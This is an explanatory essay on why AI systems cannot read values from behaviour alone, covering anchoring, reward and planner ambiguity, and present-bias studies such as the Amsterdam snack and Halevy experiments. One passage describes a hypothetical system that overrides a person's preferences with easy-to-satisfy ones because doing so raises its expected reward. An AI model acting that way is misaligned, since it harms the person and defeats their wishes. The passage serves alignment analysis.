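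Two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions, but an AI that acted on one might do the reverse of what it would do on the other. This difference in actions answers the objection that the argument proves too much because physicists can also write down silly theories that fit all their data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of tiny invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody needs to refute this theory, because an engineer who believed it would make the same predictions as everyone else and could build the same satellites.

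### The chocolate auction

Anti-rational people are hard to take seriously. Stuart Armstrong has a more ordinary example, in which a buyer bids for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that it makes sense to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. The buyer values their preferred kind at €40 and the other at €30. Before the bidding, the auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and describes the chocolate as "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. The buyer then bids as follows:

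| Chocolate | Bid after hearing 60 | Bid after hearing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, "sweet" | €50 | €30 |
| Dark, "sour" | €40 | €20 |

Two explanations fit this buyer's bids. Most people would say that the buyer prefers milk chocolate and has an anchoring bias, a tendency to drift towards a number one has just heard, which moves each bid by €10. But a buyer with no bias would bid the same way if they enjoyed naming prices close to numbers they had just heard, and the enjoyment was worth €10 to them. An assistant bidding for the biased buyer should ignore the auctioneer and bid €40 for milk chocolate. If it did that for the buyer who enjoys the numbers, it would deprive them of that enjoyment.

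The buyer might even prefer dark chocolate. Suppose the word "sweet" adds €10 to any bid and the word "sour" takes €10 off. Someone who values dark at €40 and milk at €30 would then start from €40 for milk and €30 for dark, and the random number would shift the bids from there. If this person asked an assistant to choose a bar for them, with no auctioneer present, the right choice would be dark.

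More experiments can't separate a bias from a preference on their own. Suppose we let the buyer choose which number the auctioneer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming nearby numbers should ask for 0, because they can then enjoy naming a low price. Someone who knows about their anchoring bias might ask for €40, the bid they would have made anyway, to cancel it out. A request for €40 therefore looks like a bias, but someone who likes nearby numbers and, when given the choice, also likes to hear their own valuation would ask for it too. We reject that explanation because we assume that people want money and have few tastes of this kind, which is sensible but not something we learned from the bids.

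*Three anchorings* describes three versions of a chocolate sale with the same pattern of data, but a different detail changes the price in each. In the first, it is a number the buyer has heard. In the second, one seller is polite and the other very rude. In the third, one batch of chocolate is delicious and the other disgusting. Suppose the price differs by €10 each time. Almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias, and almost nobody would say that about the disgusting chocolate. The effect of the rude seller is debatable, because rudeness doesn't change the taste, but plenty of people would rather not give a rude person their money and don't consider this a mistake.

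Another essay, *Normative assumptions*, extends the middle case. If the seller insults the buyer and the exchange is broadcast to the world, offering less seems perfectly rational, because the buyer's reputation is at stake. The essay describes rationality as largely a theory of what shouldn't matter. A random number isn't a fair reason to pay more, but we think the time of day is a fair reason to want different food, so someone who wants cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch isn't being inconsistent.

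Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if it favours one pair of biases and preferences over another that fits the same behaviour, and if it cannot be derived from observation alone. Two examples are that random numbers are irrelevant to what chocolate is worth and that people's expressions of regret are accurate.

Even the standard demonstration of irrationality, which economists call a money pump, depends on such an assumption. A person with circular preferences pays a little to swap coffee for tea, a little more to swap tea for cocoa, and more again to get the coffee back. This shows an error only if we assume the person doesn't enjoy the swapping itself, and a commenter on *Normative assumptions* points out that they might.

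### Three accounts of one shift

A date is another detail that can differ between two situations. Suppose an observer records the policy π₁ in one month and π₂ in the next. The person can have got from one to the other in any of these ways:

- **The reward changed.** The planner p stays the same, and the reward function goes from R₁ to R₂, where p(R₁) = π₁ and p(R₂) = π₂.
- **The planner changed.** The reward function R stays the same, and the planner goes from p₁ to p₂, where p₁(R) = π₁ and p₂(R) = π₂. The indifferent planner guarantees that such planners exist for any R.
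- **A fixed reward depends on the state.** Neither changes. As in the six-step argument, a single function R(s, θ) covers both months, with θ standing for the person's condition.

All of these explanations fit the tea drinker who switched to coffee. With β at 1, tea's reward was 1.39 higher than coffee's in the first month. If the reward changed, coffee's is now 1.39 higher. If the planner changed, tea's reward is still 1.39 higher, but something now inflates coffee's apparent value by twice that amount, perhaps a café's advertising. If the reward is a fixed function of the person's state, only that state has changed.

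Each account gives tea a probability of 80 per cent on every morning of the first month and 20 per cent on every morning of the second. Any record of those mornings is therefore equally probable under every account, so seeing the choices doesn't change the odds an observer assigns to these accounts.

Which drink the assistant should bring depends on why the person's choices changed. If the reward changed, the assistant should bring coffee. If advertising distorts the person's choices, the assistant should bring tea, or at least mention it. The planner might also have improved. Perhaps the person preferred coffee all along and drank tea out of habit. In that case, the assistant should bring coffee and treat the first month's choices as the mistake.

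In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong shows how little behaviour alone tells us about values, using a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a second button. We could say that the machine wants to press the first button and the switch overrides that desire, as coercive brain surgery might. We could also say that it always wanted to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, as if from tiresome social obligations. Or the machine might be fully rational throughout, and the switch changes which button gives it pleasure. Commenters object that such a machine has no values at all, any more than a retractable pen does. That seems right about the machine, but Armstrong replies that many human values work in a similar way, especially values people have not examined much, because passing considerations sway them and it is unclear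 whether those considerations ought to count.

Specific versions of each account do make testable predictions. If the café takes down its posters and the person goes back to tea, that counts against a lasting change in reward. It doesn't rule out a reward function that depends on whether the posters are up, or a second change in reward on the day they came down. An observer who finds these explanations far-fetched is probably right, but that judgement relies on a view about how often people's tastes change and what tends to change them.

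The choice between accounts matters even more when the system inferring the preferences also caused the shift. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can make a person behave as though they wanted something new. This behaviour could mean that the person is rational and now wants the new thing, or that they want what they always wanted and the system has overridden them. Suppose the system assigns a 99 per cent probability to the override account. If it leaves the person alone, they get a reward of 10. If it intervenes, they get 5 by their original preferences but 600 by the new ones, which the system picked because they are easy to satisfy. The expected reward from intervening is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 600 = 10.95, so the system intervenes, even though by its own estimate this almost certainly harms the person.

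### Predicting people does not correct their errors

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion, without a theorem, in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thinks this problem is far from solved, and very hard even for a simple person in a toy universe.

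Machine learning has a good way to judge predictions but no comparable way to judge corrections. To do better than Alice, an assistant has to discard some of her behaviour, and its model of her errors determines which part. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Better prediction doesn't produce an error model, so it can't be treated as a detail to add once prediction is good enough. He also doubts that a description of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier to write than a complete model of their behaviour.

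Simple error models can do well in narrow domains, where people come close to acting rationally. Christiano's example is driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of also concerns driving. It inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A driver who takes a poor route loses ten minutes and may well notice. Alice's dinner has effects over decades, and she has already disagreed with herself about it, so there is much less reason to think a simple error model would fit her choices.

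### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People often infer what others want, and they are usually right. For example, someone who sees a friend swear at a jammed printer doesn't conclude that the friend is enjoying it. For this reason, *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People can do it because they share assumptions about what humans are like, and the essay proposes extracting those assumptions and giving them to an AI.

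A commenter on the essay objects that the assumptions are no easier to extract than the preferences. If a friend says that Alice ordered the burger only because she was tired, that remark is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. An observer needs a planner for the friend to decide whether the friend is judging sincerely, making excuses for Alice or getting it wrong. The essay's author agrees, but doesn't think extracting the assumptions is impossible.

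I don't think the theorem gives us any reason to doubt everyday judgements about printers. It does show that their success depends on something besides observation, and people no longer share assumptions in the cases where an assistant most needs help. Most people agree about random numbers, for example, but not about rude sellers. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so an AI that took its assumptions from people would have to choose which people to take them from.

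A few weak assumptions might be enough to separate a bias from a preference. In the comments under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a reader describes picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich. The reader argues that they could have stabbed themselves instead, so we can surely discard any reward function on which they wanted to. Armstrong agrees that particular reward functions are easy to discard, but argues that so many wrong ones remain that discarding enough of them amounts to writing the right one by hand. The reader replies that each such example rules out a great many reward functions at once.

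The reader has a point about the wildest candidates, but the sandwich doesn't help separate the ones that are hard to tell apart. The buyer with an anchoring bias and the buyer who enjoys nearby numbers would both make the sandwich, and so would Alice, whether or not her order was a lapse.

A commenter on *Reward learning summary* suggests a more general assumption, which favours planners that would earn a high reward on average if given a random reward function. This counts heavily against anti-rational planners, and against indifferent ones, which do no better than chance. But it favours the perfectly rational planner most, so it would treat every error as a preference. In the auction example, it would favour the buyer who enjoys nearby numbers over the buyer with a bias.

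*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a system might succeed with a small number of assumptions. Programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the system uses them to work out roughly what people mean by a bias and a preference. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. Without the labelled examples, it can treat everything people write as just more behaviour to predict, much as we might treat a speech by a dishonest politician.

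The plan fails if biases and preferences are not two distinct kinds of thing. Armstrong notes that anchoring looks a lot like a taste and not much like hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one had expected it. The brain also seems to reuse the same processes for different purposes, as when moral views about purity draw on disgust. A system that learned from a few labels might then sort the labelled examples correctly but badly misclassify the next one. Whether biases and preferences are distinct enough in people's minds for the plan to work is an unsettled empirical question.

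### Looking inside

The theorem is about behaviour, so evidence about how a person produces their behaviour might get round it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls a very confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win.

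They then write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call, but reading them shows which player wants money. The same approach could help with chocolate. Suppose a buyer's mind passes "contains nuts" as a relevant fact to the part that sets the price, while a random number affects the price without being passed along in this way. We would then have some reason to call the effect of nuts a preference and the effect of the number a bias.

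Internal evidence can also let us state a normative assumption more briefly. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short rule that searches an agent's code for a part that scores histories and a part that chooses actions using those scores. If it finds both, it takes the scores to be the agent's reward function. The rule can be far shorter than the reward function it finds, so we can identify what a person values without describing all of it. This partly answers the worry that adding assumptions means writing the answer by hand.

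The rule would find nothing in a human brain, though, because brains don't have separate, readable parts for scoring and choosing. The poker programs are easy to interpret only because their variables have names like "cards" and "Bob's behaviour". Neuroscientists would have to work out what the corresponding signals in a brain mean, and they would also need a reason to treat some of those signals as what the person wants. If a scan showed that Alice's craving and her concern for her health both influenced her choice of dinner, it would explain her order without showing which of the two her assistant should try to satisfy.

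## When people depart from their own plans: present bias, new information or changed tastes

A preference reversal happens when someone chooses one option in advance and another when the time comes, as Alice did when she asked for healthy meals and later ordered fast food. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will "abide by it or disobey it", and researchers have documented reversals ever since. Reversals make a good test case because an experimenter can offer the same options each time and record both the plan and the later choice.

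In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They showed each person apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts, and asked which they would like at a set time the following week. A week later they came back and let people take whatever they wanted. About half had asked for fruit, but only about 20 per cent took it. Roughly seven in ten of those who had planned on fruit took an unhealthy snack instead, while only about one in twenty of the others switched to fruit.

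The people who switched may have wanted fruit all along and given in to temptation. They may have learned something during the week, such as how hungry they would be. Or they may have come to like chocolate more. Read and van Leeuwen favoured temptation as the explanation, and economists have a standard model of it.

### Discounting and present bias

Discounting a reward means giving it less weight because it comes later. Under exponential discounting, a reward that is t periods away counts for δᵗ of its full value. If δ is 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining weight with each period of delay. Someone who discounts this way never reverses a plan just because time has passed. Moving two options k periods further away multiplies both values by δᵏ, so whichever was larger stays larger.

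Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a second factor, β, which applies equally to everything that is not immediate:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here uₜ is the utility the person gets t periods from now. If β is 1, the person discounts exponentially, and if β is below 1, the person has a present bias. Economists' β measures the weight on later rewards, while the β in the Boltzmann rule measures how reliably someone picks the better option.

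Read and van Leeuwen give an example in which β is 0.5 and δ is 1. A healthy snack yields 25 when the person eats it and 200 in the next period. An unhealthy snack yields 100 in each period.

| When the person chooses | Value of fruit | Value of chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| One period ahead | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
| On the day | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |

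This person plans to eat fruit and then eats chocolate. The four scores in the reward function never change, so the reversal comes from the planner. With these scores, anyone whose β is below 0.75 will do the same, because a person chooses fruit on the day only if 25 + 200β is greater than 100 + 100β.

Read and van Leeuwen designed the experiment to account for the possibility that people had misjudged how hungry they would be. Some people planned late in the afternoon, when most were hungry, and others just after lunch, and the snacks arrived at one of those two times. Of the 50 people who were hungry both when they planned and when the snacks arrived, 11 planned on fruit, and about nine of those switched. Those who switched could have predicted their appetite from how hungry they already were. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette, even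 though they know how strong the craving is.

The plans were also influenced by how hungry people were when they made them. Among people due to get their snack after lunch, 74 per cent planned on fruit if they made the plan after lunch, but only 56 per cent did if they made it while hungry. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want chocolate after lunch a week later. So even if we treat the later choice as a lapse, we can't assume that the plan reflected what the person really wanted.

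### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Present bias can produce reversals, but so can other things. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties of preferences that earlier studies often failed to separate. Suppose we ask a student what payment would be as good as $100 received one week before it. We can ask in week 0 about payments in weeks 0 and 1 (call the answer A), in week 0 about payments in weeks 4 and 5 (B), or in week 4 about payments in weeks 4 and 5 (C).

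| Property | What it requires, for all amounts and dates | Answers that must match |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | On any given date, the ranking of two payments depends on their sizes and the gap between them, not on how far off they are | A and B |
| Time invariance | The ranking of payments at given distances from today is the same whatever today's date is | A and C |
| Time consistency | The ranking of two payments on fixed dates is the same whenever the person makes it | B and C |

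Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, a student in week 0 might find $100 now exactly as good as $104 in a week. If her preferences are time-invariant, in week 4 she will find $100 in week 4 exactly as good as $104 in week 5. If they are also stationary, she already finds those two payments equally good in week 0. She therefore ranks the week 4 and week 5 payments the same way on both dates, which is time consistency. The other two cases follow by the same kind of substitution.

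Someone who is inconsistent must therefore violate stationarity, time invariance or both. Present bias violates only stationarity, because a present-biased person favours today to the same degree whatever the date. A student who runs out of money in week 4 violates time invariance, and may break her plan without any present bias. In most experiments, people answered all the questions in one sitting, so researchers could compare only A with B. They could conclude from a mismatch that people would break their plans only by assuming that preferences do not vary with the date.

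### Payments in a weekly class

Halevy tested that assumption on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Their tutorials met every week, so nobody had to make a special trip to collect a later payment. On each line of a list, students chose between $100 sooner and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. They also completed similar lists built around $10. Halevy estimated A, B or C from the line on which a student switched to the later payment.

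In the main experiment, the students knew that they would choose again in week 4 and that a coin toss would decide which choice counted. That could have encouraged them to give the same answer twice. So Halevy ran a second experiment with a gap of five weeks. This time the students did not know they would face the same question again, and only their later answers counted. The analysis covers 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the second.

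If B and C must match exactly, 48 per cent of the students in the main experiment were time-consistent, and 42 per cent in the second. But the lists moved in steps of a dollar, so a student who was nearly indifferent could switch one line earlier or later without any real change. Allowing for this raises the figures to 60 and 56 per cent. Halevy's summary that more than half were consistent therefore depends on making this allowance.

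Halevy also reports that about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. In the main experiment, the share was 24 of 47 on the generous reading and 25 of 61 with exact matching. In the second experiment, it was a little over a third on either reading. Even the lower figures are large enough to matter. These students did not keep to their plans, but they treated near and distant payments alike when asked in a single sitting, so a standard survey would have missed their inconsistency.

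With exact matching, only three of the 117 students and five of the 59 fitted the textbook account of present bias, in which A equals C and both are higher than B. Another eight students in the main experiment looked present-biased in week 0 but then kept to their plans. Halevy suggests that these students may not have trusted the experimenter to pay them later. Such distrust is a reason to take $100 today, but it matters much less in a choice between week 4 and week 5.

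Money troubles may account for many of the broken plans. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, turning down even $110 a week later. Only four of them gave the same answers in both rounds. Eighteen of the 25 were among the 37 students who became less patient once the payment was close. If they were short of cash, as Halevy suspects, about half of the apparent present bias was a change in circumstances. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026), a study of an Italian earthquake, supports this reading. In its survey data from before the earthquake, people's reported patience moved with their own income from one period to the next.

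A failure of time invariance need not mean that anyone's tastes have changed, either. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, gives the example of someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. They had none yesterday, so they want one today. In ten days they will have had wine the day before, so they will not want one then. Their taste for occasional wine stays the same, and their earlier and later selves agree about what to drink on each day. Halevy's definition still counts this as a violation of time invariance, because it ignores what comes before and after each glass. Schwarz concludes that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the value of a good on one day does not depend on what the person has on other days, although Halevy says the paper imposes no such restriction. A student choosing between payments, for example, might receive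 a wage or owe rent on the surrounding days.

Results about money may not carry over to food. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) gave people choices about money and about tedious work, and found very little inconsistency over money but considerably more over work. Halevy attributes the difference to the design, because participants made their advance decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. The difference may also arise because the value of $100 is fairly steady from week to week, while the appeal of an hour's typing, or of a salad, depends a good deal on the day.

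### When a change of mind can prove inconsistency

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, ask what an observer can conclude if such ups and downs exist. They give the observer far more than any experiment has provided: a person's ranking of the options in advance, every ranking the person might have on the day, and the exact probability of each. Their time-consistent person ranks options in advance by how good they will be on average:

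U₀(x) = Σ f(ω) · u(x, ω), summed over the states ω

Here ω (omega) is the state the person will be in on the day, such as hungry or full, f(ω) is its probability, and u(x, ω) is how much option x is worth in that state. Such a person may change their mind constantly, but only in response to what they learn, and their plan already took the possibilities into account.

The main theorem covers options that lie along a line, such as how much of a job to do today. It assumes that on the day the person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. If the observer knows the complete advance ranking, a consistent person could have produced the data unless some pair of options is ranked one way in advance and the opposite way in every state on the day. Only a switch that happens with probability one therefore rules out consistency, and Strack and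 Taubinsky know of no study of revised choices in which that happened.

The reason is easy to see with two options. Suppose that on the day a person prefers the healthy snack with probability f, by an amount a, and otherwise prefers the unhealthy one by an amount b. A consistent person plans on the healthy snack if

f · a > (1 − f) · b

The observer can see f but cannot tell from choices how large a and b are. For any f above zero, some value of a is large enough to justify the plan.

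Strack and Taubinsky use this to reproduce the Amsterdam results without any present bias. Suppose people have a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged on the day and craving something light, which makes the unhealthy snack worth 5 less to them than the healthy one. Otherwise, the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more. Its expected advantage in advance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, so a consistent person plans to have the healthy snack. On the day, the same person switches to the unhealthy one four times out of five.

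That would have everyone planning on fruit, when only half did. So suppose that 62 per cent of people already know in advance how they will feel, and 38 per cent do not. All of the uninformed plan on fruit, as do the fifth of the informed who know they will be gorged, which makes 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 per cent. On the day, 20 per cent choose fruit. About 30 per cent of people switch from healthy to unhealthy, and nobody switches back. (The working paper gives 38 per cent, but that includes the uninformed people who turn out to be gorged and stick with fruit.)

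This matches the totals, but it is a strained explanation of the choices people made in Amsterdam. On the day, roughly a quarter of those approached after lunch took fruit, compared with a tenth of those approached late in the afternoon, so a full stomach makes fruit more attractive. But there is no evidence in the data that it makes fruit five times as attractive as chocolate is at other times. If only one person in a hundred stuck to fruit, the same argument would require that person's preference to be more than 99 times as strong as everyone else's. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on how strong a preference can be.

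Strack and Taubinsky think it is unlikely to be a coincidence that reversals in most studies lean towards immediate pleasure, and they recommend updating cautiously on that evidence. But they object to treating a lopsided pattern of switching as proof of bias, or as a measurement of how biased people are.

### One set of choices, many values of β

Measurement is the more serious problem for an assistant, which needs to know how much to discount what someone asks for in the moment. Strack and Taubinsky give the example of a person who must divide a job between two sessions and, in advance, chooses to split it evenly. On the day of the first session, the person does 45 per cent of the work on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These figures are close to what Augenblick and colleagues observed.

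The cost of doing a share x of the job in one session is θ · x^γ. Here θ is how unpleasant work is that day, and γ (gamma) is how steeply the cost rises as the person does more. On the day of the first session, the best share to do then satisfies

(γ − 1) · log(x / (1 − x)) = log(E[θ₂] / E[θ₁]) + log β

where E[θ₁] and E[θ₂] are how unpleasant the person now expects the first and second sessions to be. Someone may do less today because β is below 1, or because they have learned that the second session will be relatively easy. The choices reveal only the sum of the two terms on the right. To extract β, the observer has to assume something about what people learned:

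| What the person knows by the first session | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How unpleasant both sessions are, where the two vary independently and to the same degree | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How unpleasant both sessions are, where the second equals the first times a random factor | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How unpleasant the first session is, which is no guide to the second | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How unpleasant the first session is, where the second tends to vary less | 0.56 | 0.15 |
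| How unpleasant the first session is, where the second tends to vary more | 1.53 | 8.17 |

Every entry in the table fits the same data perfectly. The usual method of estimating β corresponds to the top row, but the true value could be higher or lower. If β is 0.15, the person barely cares about anything that isn't immediate, and if it is 8.17, they care about later sessions about eight times as much as the present one.

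The bottom row looks absurd, but it follows from the chance that the second session could be dreadful. A person facing that chance plans to do a good share of the work in the first session to be safe. On most days they then learn that the second session will probably be bearable, and a consistent person would then postpone a lot of work. The people in the example postpone only a little, so the model implies that they must be unusually considerate towards their future selves.

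We could avoid all this by assuming that nobody learns anything between planning and choosing. Then people would differ in how much they revise their plans because they differ in how biased they are, and the same people should make similar revisions the next time. Strack and Taubinsky checked this for 80 of Augenblick and colleagues' participants, who went through the procedure twice. The correlation between a person's two estimates of β was −0.08, and the data rule out anything much above 0.15, so stable differences in bias explain at most about 2 per cent of the variation in how people revised. Participants' revised divisions of the work were strongly correlated with their original ones, so they were not answering carelessly.

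This is good evidence that taste shocks and new information matter, but it doesn't show that bias is absent. If everyone had a β of 0.8, the correlation would also be near zero, because β wouldn't vary between people.

Observers who have only everyday records can infer less than experimenters can. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who make a series of choices and correctly foresee their own present bias. They prove that for any values of β and δ, some utility function reproduces the choices exactly. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result, with the discount factors playing the role of the planner, and it applies equally to IRL methods that build in such discounting.

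Abbring and colleagues show that the two factors can usually be identified if the observer can assume that certain circumstances affect a person's future but not how much they enjoy the present. Even then, the estimates are poor, because β and δ have nearly the same effect in the equations. The data can pin down their product but provide little information about either one separately. A shopper who stocks up too rarely might be present-biased, or might just not care much about the future.

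### Measuring the strength of a preference

The consistent explanation of the snack data adjusts how strongly people are assumed to prefer one snack to the other. Strack and Taubinsky address this by measuring those strengths in units of something whose value does not change between the plan and the choice, such as money that people will receive much later.

They imagine repeating the Amsterdam experiment, but also asking people, both in advance and on the day, how much of a later payment they would give up to get the snack they prefer. Suppose that in advance a person would give up $1 for the healthy snack. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy one with probability 0.8, and $5 for the healthy one with probability 0.2. The average value of the healthy snack on the day is 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20. A consistent person would have offered that average in advance, so this person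 is inconsistent. If they had offered $0.20 in advance, the same switching would have been compatible with consistency.

The method also gives a value for β. Suppose someone will agree today to do an hour's typing next week for $10 but asks for $12 to do it now, with the money arriving on the same distant date in both cases. Because the money is in the future either way, β reduces its weight in both choices, but it reduces the weight of the typing only when the typing is in the future too. Work done now therefore needs a wage 1/β times as high, so β is 10/12, or about 0.83.

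Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, found the same figure in real choices. Over seven weeks, 100 participants decided how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate. Strack and Taubinsky consider this design one of the few in which the necessary assumptions are plausible, so its result is better evidence of present bias than the much larger swings in the snack experiment.

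Those assumptions are fairly demanding. The person's mood or appetite must not affect what the money is worth to them, the money must not affect what the snack or the work is worth, and the observer must know how the value of money rises with the amount. Small sums paid far in the future come close to meeting these conditions, but a large sum paid this week does not, as Halevy's example of students with no cash shows. Strack and Taubinsky suggest that work due in a year's time could serve as the unit instead of money, because little that happens this week would change how unpleasant people expect it to be. In the version published in 2026, they sum up the condition by saying that observers can identify inconsistency where people's preferences can be "priced out".

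People may be biased about money as well as about work. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) estimated the two biases separately in an online experiment and found that assuming people are equally aware of both can distort the results.

An assistant also can't use prices to distinguish everything it would want to. In Strack and Taubinsky's test, a consistent person forecasts correctly, so someone who plans too optimistically will fail too. For example, a person who always thinks next week will be quiet will price next week's work too low. Someone whose tastes changed in a way they had not foreseen would also fail. If Alice's average price for fast food were higher in the evening than in advance, ordinary ups and downs in appetite would be a less likely explanation, but she could either be present-biased or have come to care more about enjoying her meals.

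### Demand for commitment

A simpler test would be to ask people whether they want their own options restricted. Wanting this suggests that a person expects temptation and not just new information, as with the man who stays out of the bar. Alice's instruction to her assistant was such a request. Abbring and colleagues think that willingness to restrict one's own choices may be more promising evidence than the assumptions they studied.

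Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, studied 389 customers of grocery shops in Chicago and Los Angeles, who did not know they were in an experiment. The customers ordered a basket from 20 foods for free delivery a week later. At the door, the delivery person surprised them with a chance to exchange up to four items. About 46 per cent exchanged at least one, and the revised baskets held less fruit and vegetables and more calories. Before later deliveries, customers could give up the right to make exchanges, and 53 per cent did.

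Only 44 per cent of the people who had changed their orders chose to commit, compared with 60 per cent of those who had stuck to their orders. If demand for commitment revealed present bias, we would expect the opposite. Sadoff and colleagues infer that the people with the worst self-control are the least aware of it, which fits Augenblick and Rabin's estimate that their participants understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their own present bias. But we would also see lower demand for commitment among people who had changed their orders if many of them had done so for good reasons, because they would want to be able to do it again.

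Sadoff and colleagues rejected consistent preferences in a statistical test, using a model of choice in which every option has some chance of being the favourite, as under the Boltzmann rule. Strack and Taubinsky prove that a consistent person could have produced any set of rankings with that property, so the rejection depends on the model's assumptions about how strong people's preferences are.

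Strack and Taubinsky give several reasons why demand for commitment does not settle the matter:

- People who are present-biased and know it may still refuse to commit, because they are uncertain about the future and want to stay flexible.
- People who are consistent may commit by mistake, or because they misunderstood the offer.
- People who put too much weight on the future are inconsistent too, and they may also want to bind themselves.

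Wanting to commit is still some evidence of present bias. In Augenblick and colleagues' data, people who wanted their choices restricted had an average estimated β of 0.86 in the first round, compared with 0.96 for the rest. But once Strack and Taubinsky allow for taste shocks and leave out the most extreme fifth of the estimates, the true β could be from 0.44 to 1.11 for those who wanted restrictions and from 0.73 to 1.13 for the rest. Either group could therefore be strongly present-biased or slightly biased towards the future.

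### Asking for the next plan

Alice's old instruction therefore makes present bias more likely but doesn't prove it. Her assistant could learn more by asking, once she has placed tonight's order, what she would like for dinner next Thursday. If she is present-biased, she would again choose healthy food for Thursday, then ask for fast food when Thursday came. If she now cares more about enjoying her meals, she would choose fast food for Thursday too.

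When it asks, the assistant would need to find out whether she has had news from her doctor, since that would also change what she plans for Thursday. It should also wait until she has eaten, because hunger affected the plans people made in Amsterdam. One reversal would prove little, because she might really expect to want a salad on most Thursdays, and this one could be an exception.

If Alice planned a salad and ordered a burger every Thursday for a long time, her choices would come close to the total reversal that Strack and Taubinsky's theorem requires. Someone who was only responding to new information would have started planning for the burger. Even then, the assistant would learn only that Alice's ranking depends on how close dinner is, and that she does not allow for this when she plans. To call the burger the mistake, it would still have to assume that what she wants a week ahead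 matters more than what she wants at the table.

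## Methods that keep the preference fixed and model the bias

An observer who has decided that Alice's burger is the mistake can build that assumption into the planner. The reward function stays fixed, the planner includes a bias toward whatever is close at hand, and the observer uses the data to estimate both the bias and the underlying preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for people walking to dinner.

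The people in their model choose by the Boltzmann rule but discount hyperbolically. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how strongly they discount. This fraction drops steeply at first and then levels off, so as a small reward gets close, it can come to outweigh a larger, later one.

### A walk past the donut shop

The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One branch is near the start, and the other is on the shortest road to the café. One diner takes that road, passing up the branch near the start, and then goes into the second branch. Another diner takes a longer road that avoids the second branch and eats at the café.

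The same preference could produce both walks. Suppose, for example, that the café is worth 15, a donut is worth 6, and k is 1.

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the second donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut, nearer branch | 4 | 6/5 = 1.2 | – |
| Donut, branch on the café road | 5 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/1 = 6 |
| Café by the short road | 7 | 15/8 = 1.88 | 15/3 = 5 |
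| Café by the long road | 9 | 15/10 = 1.5 | – |

A naive diner assumes they will keep ranking the options as they do now. They take the short road, expecting to reach the café, but give in to the donut on the way. A sophisticated diner foresees that the short road would end in a donut, which is worth only 1 when judged from the start, so they take the long road.

The observer has to infer the café's value from the walks. If a donut is worth 6 and k is 1, the naive diner's walk implies that the café is worth between 9.6 and 18. If it were worth less, the diner would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, they would have walked past the second one.

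Evans and colleagues treated k as unknown. They put equal prior probability on a range of values for the diner's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and on the diner being naive, sophisticated or consistent, then computed how probable each combination was given the walk. This let them compare temptation with other explanations, such as false beliefs. The noodle shop is on the long road, so a diner who ended up at the café might have been heading for noodles without knowing that the shop was closed.

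### How the model compared with human judges

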